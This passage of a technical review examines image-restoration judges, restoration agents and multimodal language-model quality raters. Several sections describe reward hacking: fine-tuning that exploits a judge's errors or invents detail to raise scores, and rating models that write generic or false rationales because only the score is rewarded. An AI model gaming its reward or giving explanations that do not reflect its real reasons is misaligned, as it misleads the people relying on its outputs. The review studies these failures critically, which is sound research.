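with MUSIQ there to discourage blur. They also tried each judge alone. These are the results on RealSR, where lower is better for LPIPS, VHA+ and VHA:

| Added to the training loss | MUSIQ | PSNR | LPIPS | VHA+ | VHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VOSR as released) | 70.00 | 23.77 | 0.286 | 0.928 | 1.019 |
| MUSIQ | 75.89 | 23.04 | 0.360 | 1.172 | 1.372 |
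| VHA+ | 51.31 | 25.78 | 0.224 | 0.565 | 0.874 |
| Both | 70.98 | 24.29 | 0.282 | 0.641 | 0.949 |

Training on MUSIQ alone raised the MUSIQ score by almost 6 points and VHA by 35%. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation because it shows that training on a no-reference score can add invented detail. Training on VHA+ alone reduced hallucination, but MUSIQ fell to 51. Training on both improved every measure in the table.

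The size of the improvement is less certain. With both judges, VHA+ fell by 31% but VHA by only 7%. On DRealSR, another set of real photographs, VHA+ fell by 34% and VHA by 5%. Part of the fall in VHA+ probably came from the training exploiting errors in that measure. Scale doesn't account for the larger fall, because the six original methods differ less on VHA+ than on VHA, so a real improvement should have moved VHA+ less.

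VHA+ makes this possible because very different images can have nearly the same 768-number feature vector. Some of the gain is probably real, since PSNR and LPIPS also improved and neither was part of the loss. But Ryou and colleagues report no human ratings of the fine-tuned model's outputs, and longer training could widen the gap. Running VHA on a sample of outputs during training would help detect this, although VHA+ learned from VHA and may share its mistakes.

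Ren and colleagues had already tried a similar combination in 2025. They fine-tuned SeeSR with a reward that combined MUSIQ with the similarity between the DINOv2 features of the output and the original, and they passed the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. The Hallucination Score rose from 2.99 to 3.85 and MUSIQ from 68.7 to 70.3. GPT-4o, which assigns the Hallucination Score, was not part of the reward, so its score is a more independent check than VHA is for VHA+.

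Ordinary fidelity measures can improve while hallucination gets worse, as happened in another of their runs. When they replaced the DINOv2 features with pixel error and kept MUSIQ in the reward, one setting raised MUSIQ to 75.0 and PSNR from 23.68 to 25.63, but the model's Hallucination Score fell to 1.61, far below where it started. LPIPS did get worse, from 0.319 to 0.435.

### Photographs without an original

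VHA, VHA+ and the Hallucination Score all require the true image, so they can be used in training but can't check the restoration of a new photograph when the true image isn't available.

Kim and colleagues tested how well a detector can identify false structures without the original scan. They trained a small network on their altered brain scans, giving it only the degraded scan and the restored one. They then measured the probability that it ranks a scan with false structures as more suspicious than one without. This was 0.91 when the false structures contradicted the input and 0.77 when they were consistent with it. On real outputs of restoration networks, it was 0.73, but the labels for those outputs are uncertain because two experts who marked false regions in 50 images agreed poorly.

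The 0.77 is consistent with the argument about the number plate. Brains resemble one another, so a detector can learn which structures are unlikely, and the planted structures may also have left traces of how they were made. A detector has less information to use in a photograph of a street. If a 0 and a 1 are equally likely on the plate and both fit the input, no detector can do better than guess which one was there.

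## Judges that steer restoration at run time

A photograph can be dark, noisy and blurred at once, but most restoration networks correct only one of these problems. A restoration agent combines several networks. It identifies what is wrong with the photograph, runs a tool such as a denoiser or a deblurring network, and scores the result with a judge, usually a no-reference one. It then either keeps the result or returns to the earlier image. The tools' weights never change, but the judge's scores determine which of many possible images the user receives.

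The order in which an agent applies restoration tools affects the result. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this on small, rainy photographs with AgenticIR, the agent they introduced in *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems*. When the agent removed the rain first and then enlarged the image, rain remained in 26% of the results. When it enlarged the image first, rain remained in 63%, because the deraining tools couldn't handle the enlarged streaks. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. In *RestoreAgent*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) count 162 plans for three kinds of damage with three tools each (3! orders times 3³ choices of tool).

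### Q-Agent's loop

Q-Agent, which Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Q-Agent*, builds its plan one step at a time:

1. A multimodal language model answers a yes-or-no question about each of eight kinds of damage: noise, motion blur, defocus blur, JPEG artifacts, low light, low resolution, haze and rain.
2. For every kind it finds, the agent runs the matching tools on the current image.
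3. The agent scores all the results and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining damage. It stops when none is left, or when no result scores higher than the current image.

With four kinds of damage and one tool for each, this takes at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 tool runs. Trying every order would take 64 runs, even if orders that start the same way share their early results. Zhou and colleagues describe the amount of computation as linear, although n kinds of damage can require n(n + 1)/2 runs.

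The best first step doesn't always lead to the best final image. In the team's experiment, keeping the two best images at each step instead of one raised PSNR from 22.58 to 23.71 and the time per image from 21 to 29 seconds.

The stopping rule also makes it easy for the agent to apply too many tools. Suppose four tools remain and none of them changes the image's quality. If the judge's errors on the current image and the four results are independent, at least one result will outscore the current image 80% of the time, and the agent will keep it. The errors on such similar images are probably not independent, so the true figure should be lower. The list of damage from step 1 limits the problem, since the agent only runs tools for damage it has found.

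### Averaging measures with different ranges

Q-Agent scores an image with

quality = (CPBD + CLIP-IQA + HyperIQA − NIQE − BRISQUE) / 5

CPBD estimates how much of the blur along edges is visible. Lower NIQE and BRISQUE scores mean better quality, so the formula subtracts them.

Zhou and colleagues don't mention rescaling the five measures before averaging them. CPBD and CLIP-IQA range from 0 to 1, NIQE is often between 3 and 8, and BRISQUE goes up to about 100. The last column of the invented example below divides NIQE by 10 and BRISQUE by 100 before averaging.

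| Result | CPBD | CLIP-IQA | HyperIQA | NIQE | BRISQUE | Raw average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 30 | −6.38 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 27 | −5.98 | 0.09 |

Result A is much better on three measures and slightly worse on BRISQUE. B still has the better raw average, because its three-point lead on BRISQUE is larger than A's combined lead on the other measures. If Q-Agent averaged raw values, its choices would therefore depend mostly on BRISQUE. Some versions of HyperIQA also have scores that run to 100, and with one of those, BRISQUE and HyperIQA would together determine the result.

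Q-Agent uses a plain average of five judges' scores, which may underuse the better judges. Zhou and colleagues had people rate images from their own dataset, Q-Degrade, and found an SRCC of 0.725 for CLIP-IQA, 0.623 for HyperIQA, 0.577 for BRISQUE, 0.470 for CPBD and 0.422 for NIQE. A regression that combined all five and was fitted to human ratings reached 0.812, but they don't report an SRCC for the plain average. They justify using it by saying that the fitted weights were nearly equal.

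If the weights were nearly equal, the team probably rescaled the measures, at least for the regression. Equal weights would then support averaging the rescaled measures, not the raw ones. Anyone who implements the published formula as written may get a much worse judge, because a raw average would rank images almost as BRISQUE does, with an SRCC near 0.58.

### What Q-Agent gains from its score

Zhou and colleagues compared several methods of choosing the order of the tools on Q-Degrade, whose images they had damaged in up to four ways.

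| How the order is chosen | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.64 | 0.192 |
| By human experts looking at the image | 20.19 | 0.202 |
| By a search with rollback | 21.04 | 0.184 |
| By Q-Agent's score | 22.58 | 0.153 |

Q-Agent's score includes neither PSNR nor LPIPS, so this is good evidence that the judge helped. The team says the rollback search did worse because it lacked quality guidance.

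Order alone may not explain why Q-Agent's PSNR is almost 4 points higher than that of random order. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled AgenticIR's plans, PSNR fell by only 0.3 to 0.8. Q-Agent also uses its score to choose between tools for the same task and to decide when to stop, and either could account for much of the difference.

Q-Agent also had little opportunity to select invented detail. None of the tools it used most often is a diffusion model.

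### Checking for one kind of damage at a time

AgenticIR uses DepictQA, a multimodal language model built to describe image quality, as its judge. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it to rate the severity of each kind of damage in words from "very low" to "very high". They chose this over a single quality score because a single score can't show whether a particular kind of damage is gone.

After each tool runs, DepictQA rates the damage that the tool was meant to remove. If the rating is "very low", AgenticIR accepts the result and skips the remaining tools for that task. If the best rating is "low", it compares the results rated "low" in pairs and keeps the winner. If no tool gets the damage down to "low", the step fails. AgenticIR then returns to the image from before that step, and GPT-4, which plans the order of tasks, puts a different task first. If every order fails, AgenticIR continues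 from the best of the failed results.

AgenticIR accepts the first good result, which applies less selection pressure than Q-Agent's search for the highest score because an image with an inflated score gains no advantage over an acceptable one. But the method depends on how well the judge recognises each kind of damage. On test images, the fine-tuned DepictQA detected at least 91% of the cases of noise, rain, haze and JPEG artifacts, but only 65% of defocus blur and low light and 52% of motion blur. AgenticIR will not try to remove blur that the judge has missed. The same judge also checks the deblurred image, so an image that is still blurred could pass.

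Compared with running AgenticIR without these checks, using the judge to check results and choose between tools lowered LPIPS by about 0.02 to 0.03 and raised MUSIQ by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The evidence for rollback is more mixed, and the table covers only the 20% of cases in which rollback occurred.

| Test images | LPIPS with rollback | LPIPS without | MUSIQ with rollback | MUSIQ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
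| Two kinds of damage, familiar combinations | 0.325 | 0.307 | 59.87 | 58.70 |
| Two kinds of damage, new combinations | 0.335 | 0.359 | 57.43 | 55.94 |
| Three kinds of damage, new combinations | 0.460 | 0.463 | 49.64 | 46.73 |

Rollback raised MUSIQ in every group, but it brought the images clearly closer to the originals in only one. In the first group, it moved them further away. Most of the benefit of AgenticIR's judge therefore seems to come from choosing between tools.

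### Moving the judge's work into training

Trying many tools on every photograph is slow. Zhou and colleagues measured 77 seconds per image for AgenticIR on Q-Degrade. RestoreAgent avoids most of this search at run time by doing it in advance. The RestoreAgent team damaged images, ran every possible plan on each one and scored the results, then fine-tuned a multimodal language model to predict the best-scoring plan from the damaged image. The main part of the training data has more than 23,000 examples.

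Users can choose the scoring function, which can be full-reference because the team has the originals of these images. If the judge gives higher scores to over-sharpened images, the training data will contain the most over-sharpened of as many as 162 results, and the model will learn to recommend the plans that produce such results.

RestoreAgent can also re-examine the image after each step and return to an earlier version if the result is poor. Zhou and colleagues measured its run time at 94 seconds per image, but they had to use an unofficial reimplementation, so the original system's speed may differ.

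Later agents try to reduce the number of trials or learn better plans. In *Multi-Agent Image Restoration*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) use one model to plan the work and specialists for each kind of damage. They report that it runs more efficiently than the previous agent, with competitive results. *Restore-R1* (2025) trains a small agent by reinforcement learning to choose tools and their order, using feedback from a multimodal language model. Although this feedback does not train the restoration tools, the agent could still learn to choose plans that exploit the judge.

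*Hybrid Agents for Image Restoration* (2025) raises a different objection to restoring an image step by step. Kinds of damage interact, and each tool can produce an image unlike those the next tool was trained on. The judge may have the same problem, because a photograph processed by three networks differs from the photographs in most rating datasets.

### 4KAgent's threshold and weights

4KAgent enlarges images to about 4,000 pixels across and repairs other damage on the way. Zuo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *4KAgent*, run every tool for a task and keep the result with the highest value of

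score = HPSv2 + Q/4, with Q = (1 − NIQE/10) + 0.01 · MUSIQ + MANIQA + CLIP-IQA

HPSv2 compares the image with a caption written by a language model. Unlike Q-Agent's published formula, this formula explicitly rescales NIQE and MUSIQ so that neither can dominate the other measures.

The agent rolls back when the best result scores 0.5 or less, which is a low threshold. On B100, a standard set of 100 photographs, outputs from 4KAgent's super-resolution mode would average about 0.69 from Q/4 alone, before HPSv2 is added. Even outputs from a plain SwinIR network trained for fidelity would average 0.52.

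The threshold is also the same for every photograph. The agent can therefore keep a result after a tool lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, but it treats the step as a failure when a tool raises a badly damaged photograph's score from 0.3 to 0.45. Comparing each result with the image before the step, as Q-Agent does, would avoid both mistakes.

Faces have a separate score, which adds face quality and similarity to the input face. The similarity is a cosine, which ranges from -1 to 1, and its weight is 0.001. Changing a face into a completely different person would therefore lower the score by at most 0.002, and a quality gain of 0.003 would outweigh that. With the published weights, identity hardly affects the score, although Zuo and colleagues say that the score takes it into account.

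### Choosing among tools compared with using one

When 4KAgent's only task is super-resolution, it simply picks the best of five results. A comparison with one of those five tools, the diffusion model PiSA-SR, shows what the selection achieved. These are the averages on B100:

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | DISTS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
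|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR every time | 25.00 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 4.04 | 0.738 | 68.47 | 0.683 |
| 4KAgent's choice | 24.64 | 0.239 | 0.161 | 3.86 | 0.755 | 69.42 | 0.685 |

4KAgent did better on the four measures that make up its own score (NIQE, CLIP-IQA, MUSIQ and MANIQA) and worse on all three that compare the output with the original image. LPIPS and DISTS were also worse on the other four standard test sets. People might still prefer 4KAgent's choices, because LPIPS and DISTS are weak guides to how diffusion outputs look. But the gains on the four measures can't establish this, because the agent used those measures to select its outputs.

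How much harm selection can do depends on the tools it chooses from. 4KAgent also has a mode in which all five tools are networks trained to match the original. In that mode, its PSNR on B100 was 28.09, close to the best single tool's 28.12. None of these networks adds much detail of its own, so even a poor choice among them does little harm.

### The limit of selection

As shown earlier, if the judge's score and human ratings are jointly normal with correlation r, only a fraction r² of the points gained by best-of-N carries over to human ratings. Measured in standard deviations, the expected gain in human ratings is r times the gain in score. The highest score among 16 independent images is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in human ratings is 1.77r standard deviations.

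The table uses Q-Align's PLCC on DISRQAD, calculated across outputs from many different scenes.

| Number of images | Perfect judge | Q-Align, non-diffusion outputs (r = 0.758) | Q-Align, diffusion outputs (r = 0.487) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.78 | 1.14 |

A perfect judge would gain 0.85 from only three images, about as much as Q-Align gains from 16 diffusion outputs. Extra images also bring diminishing returns. Going from 16 to 64 diffusion outputs quadruples the work but adds only 0.28.

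These figures apply when the images are independent draws from one distribution and the relation between score and rating holds even for the highest scores. An agent's candidates fit the first condition poorly, because they come from a handful of different tools. The judge may also be least reliable at the highest scores, which would make the real gain smaller.

Choosing among versions of one photograph may gain less for another reason, which is that they differ less in quality than images of different scenes. Set the standard deviation of human ratings over all diffusion outputs to 1. A correlation of 0.487 then implies that the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1.79. If versions of one photograph vary half as much in quality and the error stays the same size, the correlation drops to 0.27. The best of 16 then gains

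1.77 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.24

instead of 0.86. This may be too pessimistic, since part of the judge's error comes from the scene and cancels out when every candidate shows the same one. If the error also halved, the gain would be 0.43.

Selection limits the damage from rare flaws. If a flaw appears in one output in 1,000, the one the judge picks from 16 will have it at most 1.6% of the time, however highly the judge scores the flaw. Training has no such limit because each update can make the flaw more common.

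This protection disappears when one of the tools produces the flaw regularly. In *MagnifiQ*, Reddy, Savani and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a diffusion restoration model. They describe the version without self-attention, the part of the network that relates distant areas of an image, as prone to hallucinations. Yet it had the highest MUSIQ score on all three test sets. On RealSR, it scored 64.35, compared with 59.61 for the version they chose for their final system. An agent choosing between these two versions by MUSIQ would probably pick the one that hallucinates more often.

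## Written rationales and whether they rest on the image

A restoration agent can compare scores to tell which of two results is better, but not what is still wrong with either. A rationale, the text in which a judge explains its score, can describe those flaws. If the rationale names motion blur, the agent can run a deblurring tool or pass the text to a restoration model that accepts instructions. People can also check a rationale against the picture, which they can't do with a score alone.

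Neither use works if the rationale is wrong, and a multimodal language model can write a convincing one for almost any score. Suppose a photograph shows a cyclist blurred by motion under a slightly noisy sky, and people rate it 2.6, mainly because of the blur. A judge also scores it 2.6, but explains that noise in the sky spoils the picture. One can ask three separate questions about this rationale:

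- Does the text point to the right place? The sky really is noisy, but the text misses the cyclist.
- Does the score depend on the text? The judge writes the rationale first, but it can still use the image when it writes the score, so it might have given 2.6 whatever the text was.
- Does the text name the real cause? It does not, because removing the noise would hardly change people's ratings.

### From imitation to rewards for the score

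Early judges of this kind, such as Q-Instruct and DepictQA, learned by imitation. Each training image comes with a written description, and the model learns to reproduce it by minimising

loss = −Σ log p(word_t | earlier words, image, question)

According to *Zoom-IQA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DepictQA's descriptions start from artificial damage of a known type. This makes the stated cause reliable, but real photographs often have several flaws at once, and nobody has a list of them. The training loss also weights every word equally, so a model can lower it by learning which phrases usually occur together. Li and colleagues warn that such models may fall back on templates.

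Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 use GRPO instead. For each photograph, the model generates a group of answers, each with a rationale and a score, and the reward depends mainly on the score. This training needs human ratings but no written descriptions. Q-Insight also learns to identify distortions (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Q-Hawkeye*), which gives it some direct practice in naming flaws.

VisualQuality-R1 learns from comparisons between photographs. From the mean μ and variance v of its scores for each photograph, one can calculate the probability that photograph i is better than photograph j:

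p = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(v_i + v_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 3.6 and 3.2 and variances of 0.04, p is 0.92. The reward is high when p matches people's preference, and the rationale doesn't enter the formula.

### How a wrong reason gets reinforced

Take the photograph of the cyclist again, with its MOS of 2.6, and suppose that the model writes four answers. Xie and colleagues use the accuracy reward

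reward = exp(−|score − MOS| / 0.3)

which gives these results for the invented answers below:

| Flaw named in the rationale | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 3.1 | 0.19 | −0.61 |
| JPEG blocks (there are none) | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Motion blur | 2.3 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Noise | 3.4 | 0.07 | −0.94 |

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, so the false claim about JPEG blocks becomes more likely and both correct mentions of motion blur become less likely.

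Over thousands of photographs, mistakes like this partly cancel out, because a false reason unrelated to the score will accompany bad scores as often as good ones. But the reward does little to favor a true rationale unless writing it helps the model score accurately. An accurate score doesn't require a rationale, since DeQA writes none and still agrees with people slightly better than Q-Insight does on KonIQ-10k. The model can therefore write something that suits every photograph with little risk to its reward.

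### Rationales that fit any image

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) observed this habit in *IE-Critic-R1*. Their judge scores images that a program has edited to follow an instruction, such as adding a pair of glasses. When they applied reinforcement learning without first training the model on written rationales, the accuracy reward rose but the rationales became short and rigid. On the AI-generated images in AGIQA-3K, the model might write that assessment involves "evaluating details such as detail, realism, and overall composition" and then give its score.

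A sentence that stays the same from image to image is useless to an editor, and it can't be the reason the scores differ. Qu and colleagues call this repetition reward hacking. They saw it less often on edited images, which they think demand more reasoning.

The remedy was to train the model first on a mix of rationales written by GPT-4o and examples that contain only a score. The table shows the average of PLCC and SRCC on the paper's own dataset of edited images.

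| First stage of training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.794 |
| Scores only | 0.821 | – |
| Rationales only | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| Rationales and scores | 0.830 | 0.866 |

The remedy improved accuracy, but it doesn't ensure that the rationales are true. The published prompt is for GPT-4o to expand a human comment, but it includes only the two images, the editing instruction and four human scores. GPT-4o therefore had to come up with reasons for scores it had been given, and a model trained to imitate these rationales may learn to do the same.

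Scores can become more accurate without longer answers, although Qu and colleagues treat longer answers as a sign of better reasoning. During reinforcement learning, answers grew to about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) with the mixed first stage. With the rationales-only first stage, they shrank from 374 tokens to 337 while accuracy rose from 0.803 to 0.845. Length also doesn't show whether the text names the real cause.

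### Choosing a region to inspect

Zoom-IQA first describes the whole image and classifies the case as easy or hard. For a hard case, it outputs the coordinates of a region, receives an enlarged crop and assesses the image again.

To teach the model this procedure, Liang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rationales for photographs from KonIQ-10k, and kept about 7,000 after two checks. In one check, Gemini is given the start of a rationale and completes it both with and without the photograph. If the score, the region and the uncertainty hardly change, Gemini could have finished the answer without the photograph, so Liang and colleagues discard the example. In the other check, a language model compares the rationale with the image and with measurements such as brightness and sharpness.

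The check without the photograph favours scores that depend on the image, so it may also discard good rationales. If a rationale's opening lines already describe severe blur, a low score follows from them and the photograph adds little.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = format + score accuracy + 2 · ranking accuracy

where the format term checks that the answer has all its parts, including "Directions for Improvement" and "Issues to Avoid". No term checks whether the crop contains a flaw or whether the text is true, so a wrong reason can still gain from a correct score.

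Choosing the region did improve the scores, as these SRCC values show:

| Version | KonIQ-10k | KADID-10k | CSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no zooming | 0.812 | 0.613 | 0.637 |
| Always zooms into the centre | 0.876 | 0.661 | 0.677 |
| Zooms into a region it chooses | 0.922 | 0.700 | 0.754 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the regions where damage matters. However, the model's crops had their largest advantage over the centre crop on CSIQ, where blur, noise or compression covers the whole image rather than one region. The crops may instead help because they show detailed content in which damage is easy to see.

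Zoom-IQA also compares the crops with the output of QAGNet, a network that predicts which parts of an image attract attention. Predicted attention was about twice as dense inside Zoom-IQA's crops as in the whole image. For the untrained model, whose crops covered about 65% of the image, it was hardly denser. This comparison tests whether the crops cover the main subject. Focusing there is often sensible, since people care more about a blurred face than a blurred hedge, but a flaw in the background can also lower a rating.

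### Marking where the damage is

A more direct test would compare the region a judge points to with a region people have marked as damaged. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Q-Ground and Grounding-IQA, both from 2024, link descriptions of quality to places in the image. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets from both papers include masks of the distorted areas, but object that a mask doesn't show how much each area affected people's overall rating. For example, a mask might correctly mark a noisy sky and a blurred cyclist without showing that the cyclist affected the rating more. Masks can therefore be used to check whether a rationale points to the right place, but not whether it names what caused the rating. The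 flaw maps used to train FinPercep-RM have the same limitation.

### Tools that make damage visible

Zooming makes a region larger, but some damage is hard to see at any size. Tool-IQA, from 2026, therefore gives the judge a gamma corrector as well as a magnifier. Gamma correction changes each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to

new brightness = old brightness^γ

With γ = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and noise hidden in the shadows appears.

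This extra evidence could also mislead the judge. If viewers couldn't see the noise in the original photograph, it didn't lower their ratings, so a rationale that attributes a low rating to it would be wrong even though the noise is real. Li and colleagues point out that Tool-IQA's training still depends mainly on the rating.

*IQA-T1* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model 15 kinds of evidence about an image. One tool subtracts a denoised copy from the photograph, which leaves a map of the noise. Another shows the image's frequencies, where regular patterns stand out. Wu and colleagues argue that language models need this help because their internal description of an image hardly changes when someone adds noise or blur.

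GPT-4o wrote the training examples from templates designed by people. Each example contains tool calls, an interpretation of their output and a score. About 11,000 examples passed a check for suitable tools and sound reasoning. In the reinforcement learning stage, score accuracy then has a weight of 5 and tool use a weight of 1. Using any one to four different tools earns the full tool reward, so on a blurred photograph a noise map earns as much as a sharpness map. Wu and colleagues made this rule permissive on purpose, because real photographs often have several flaws and more than one set of tools can be suitable.

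To test whether the evidence matters, they trained one version with real tool output and another with empty placeholders in its place. Real output raised the SRCC on KonIQ-10k from 0.817 to 0.901, and the average over seven datasets from 0.680 to 0.738. The evidence images therefore improve scoring, but this comparison may overstate how much. The placeholder version was trained on text interpreting maps it never received. This taught it to make up observations, which could have made it worse than a model trained without tools.

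They also varied the choice of tools:

| Tools used | Tools per photograph | SRCC on KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.841 |
| Three at random | 3 | 0.854 |
| The same three every time | 3 | 0.869 |
| Chosen by the model | 2.34 | 0.925 |

The model performed best with the tools it selected and worst with all 15. Irrelevant evidence apparently hurt its performance, although unfamiliar combinations of tools may also have contributed.

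Both experiments measure the accuracy of the score, so neither shows whether the score depends on the written interpretation. To test that, one could keep the image and the tool output the same, change "strong noise" to "almost no noise" in the rationale, and let the model write a new score. If the score stayed the same, that would show it doesn't depend on the text. The main experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues don't include such a test.

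### Training on damaged copies

Xie and colleagues address the more basic problem that a judge's output may hardly change when the photograph gets worse. They made a damaged copy of each training photograph by adding noise or blur, compressing it heavily as a JPEG, or darkening it. GPT-4o flagged about 610 of roughly 6,800 copies as indistinguishable from the original. People checked the flagged copies and agreed on 31, which the team replaced.

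Q-Hawkeye then trains with GRPO on the human ratings, plus a term that rewards a large value of

D = average of [log p(answer | original) − log p(answer | damaged copy)]

over the answers it wrote for the original. If the model ignores the damage, each answer is equally probable for both images and D is zero. If an answer contains the word "sharp", with a probability of 0.9 given the original and 0.3 given the copy, that word alone adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. A further penalty discourages the model from increasing D by writing at random.

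The next table gives SRCC values for this term and for a variant that hides part of the photograph instead of damaging it.

| Training | KonIQ-10k | KADID-10k | CSIQ | AGIQA-3K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.885 | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.768 |
| Plus masked copies | 0.870 | 0.670 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| Plus damaged copies | 0.936 | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.745 |

Masking did worse than using no extra term. Xie and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model to detect missing content instead of lower quality. Using damaged copies helped on all three sets of photographs but not on AI-generated images. KADID-10k and CSIQ contain much the same kinds of damage as the copies, so some of the gain on those two sets may come from training on similar damage.

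The exact size of these gains is doubtful. Q-Hawkeye also gives less weight to photographs on which its scores vary, multiplying the advantage by exp(−0.2u), where u is the variance divided by its maximum of 4. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.99. Xie and colleagues report that this weighting alone raised the SRCC on KonIQ-10k from 0.885 to 0.908. A change of about 1% in the weights seems too small to explain that gain, so results may vary considerably from one training run to the next.

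When the model trained on ratings alone, the gap between its scores for a photograph and for a damaged copy shrank towards zero as training went on, whereas with the extra term the gap grew. Rewarding only the rating can therefore make a judge less sensitive to damage.

However, D rewards any difference between the answers, whether or not they describe the damage correctly. A model could raise D by starting with "This picture" for clean photographs and "This image" for damaged ones, or by blaming noise for every kind of damage. A model has to react to damage to name its cause, but it can react without naming the cause correctly.

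In Xie and colleagues' example, a photograph of an engine, the score changes more than the explanation. Without the extra term, the model scored the original 3.85 and the damaged copy 3.25, and described the copy as blurry and lacking detail. With the term, it scored them 3.55 and 2.15, and described the copy as pixelated, slightly grainy and lacking fine detail. The second description is more specific, but both mention the loss of detail. People had rated the original 3.62, but the example gives no human rating for the copy, so we can't tell whether 2.15 is more accurate than 3.25.

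### AI models as graders of rationales

The main experiments in these four studies measure agreement with human ratings, but people did not grade the rationales in any of them. Liang and colleagues had two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, grade the rationales instead. Each model received the photograph, the rationale and measurements such as brightness and sharpness, and graded four qualities from 1 to 9. The table shows the grades for two of these qualities on KonIQ-10k.

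| Judge | Accuracy (Gemini) | Confidence (Gemini) | Accuracy (GPT-5 mini) | Confidence (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepictQA | 5.40 | 7.96 | 4.54 | 7.80 |
| Q-Insight | 7.17 | 6.93 | 5.32 | 6.15 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 7.29 | 7.57 | 6.10 | 6.79 |
| Zoom-IQA | 8.72 | 8.60 | 6.93 | 7.98 |

DepictQA has the lowest accuracy from both graders but the second-highest confidence, so a confident tone is weak evidence of accuracy. Zoom-IQA scored highest on accuracy with both graders, which is some evidence that its descriptions match the photographs better.

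The graders may favour Zoom-IQA, though. A larger Gemini model wrote Zoom-IQA's training rationales, and Zoom-IQA leads VisualQuality-R1 by 1.43 points when Gemini is the grader but by only 0.83 when GPT-5 mini is. On SPAQ the two leads are nearly equal, so this preference can't explain all of Zoom-IQA's advantage. One of the checks on the training rationales also used brightness and sharpness measurements much like those the graders received, so Zoom-IQA may have learned to write about what the graders can easily confirm.

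Even an accurate rationale may not name the real cause. The remark about the noisy sky, for example, would pass a check for accuracy. A study with people could test both accuracy and cause. Viewers could first pick which of two photographs with the same score a rationale describes, which would expose text that fits any image. They could then choose the flaw they most want repaired, and the researchers could compare it with the flaw given as the cause in the rationale.

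### Rationales as instructions for restoration

Liang and colleagues also tried the rationales with SUPIR, a restoration model that takes text along with the damaged photograph. They replaced the LLaVA description that SUPIR normally uses with text from three judges, and restored artificially damaged photographs from the DIV2K dataset.

| Source of the text | PSNR | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
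| Q-Insight | 22.44 | 0.486 | 0.575 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 22.38 | 0.490 | 0.593 |
| LLaVA | 21.57 | 0.497 | 0.618 |
| Zoom-IQA | 21.31 | 0.546 | 0.677 |

The paper emphasises Zoom-IQA's lead on the no-reference scores, but Zoom-IQA's text also gave the lowest PSNR. PSNR ranks the four sources of text in the reverse order of MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. Zoom-IQA's text may simply have led SUPIR to invent more detail.

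Zoom-IQA's rationales had little advantage over LLaVA's ordinary captions when used with DreamClear, a restoration model that accepts longer text. On RealLQ250, the MUSIQ score was 66.97 with the rationales and 66.55 with the captions, and the MANIQA scores were almost identical. If the rationales identified what was wrong with each photograph, one might expect them to help more, although DreamClear may make poor use of such information.

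The experiment also lacks a control for generic instructions. Asking for sharp, fine detail could raise the no-reference scores of almost any restored photograph, whatever was wrong with it. Giving SUPIR the same request for every photograph, or a rationale written for a different photograph, would show how much of the effect comes from the judge's specific diagnosis.

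## Testing a rationale by editing the image

If noise is what spoils a photograph, removing it should make the photograph look better. MR-IQA-2, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, uses this idea to train a judge that writes rationales. Training usually rewards such judges for the rating alone, so it can reward a false rationale when the rating is correct. MR-IQA-2 also edits the photograph as the rationale suggests, and rewards the rationale if a second judge prefers the result.

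### Actor, editor and judge

The system trains one model, the actor, and keeps two others, the editor and the judge, frozen. The actor starts as Qwen3.5-4B, a multimodal language model with about four billion parameters. For each photograph, it writes evidence describing the flaws, then a solution proposing a repair, and finally a rating. The editor, FLUX.2 [klein], is given the solution but not the evidence, and changes the photograph accordingly. The judge, another copy of Qwen3.5-4B already trained on human ratings, scores the original photograph (J₀) and the edited one (J₁).

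Li and colleagues give the actor's full answer for a photograph of a red bicycle against a brick wall. In the evidence, the actor lists "significant color cast and noise" and describes the wall and the frame as dull. In the solution, it recommends super-resolution to enhance fine detail, and then a "super-smooth" sky, road, bicycle, wall and ground. The rating is 4.3.

Smoothing might reduce the noise, but nothing in the solution corrects the colour. The rating is also surprisingly high for a photograph with "significant" flaws, since the judge's average for unedited test images is 2.84.

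That example stops after the edit, without scores from the judge. In a later run of the released code on a single image, Li and colleagues recorded a rise from 3.42 to 4.12. Suppose the bicycle photograph gained the same amount, so that Δs = J₁ − J₀ = 0.70. In the two training runs that the team audited in detail, the reward for the reasoning is

reward = sign(Δs) · (1 − exp(−Δs²/2))

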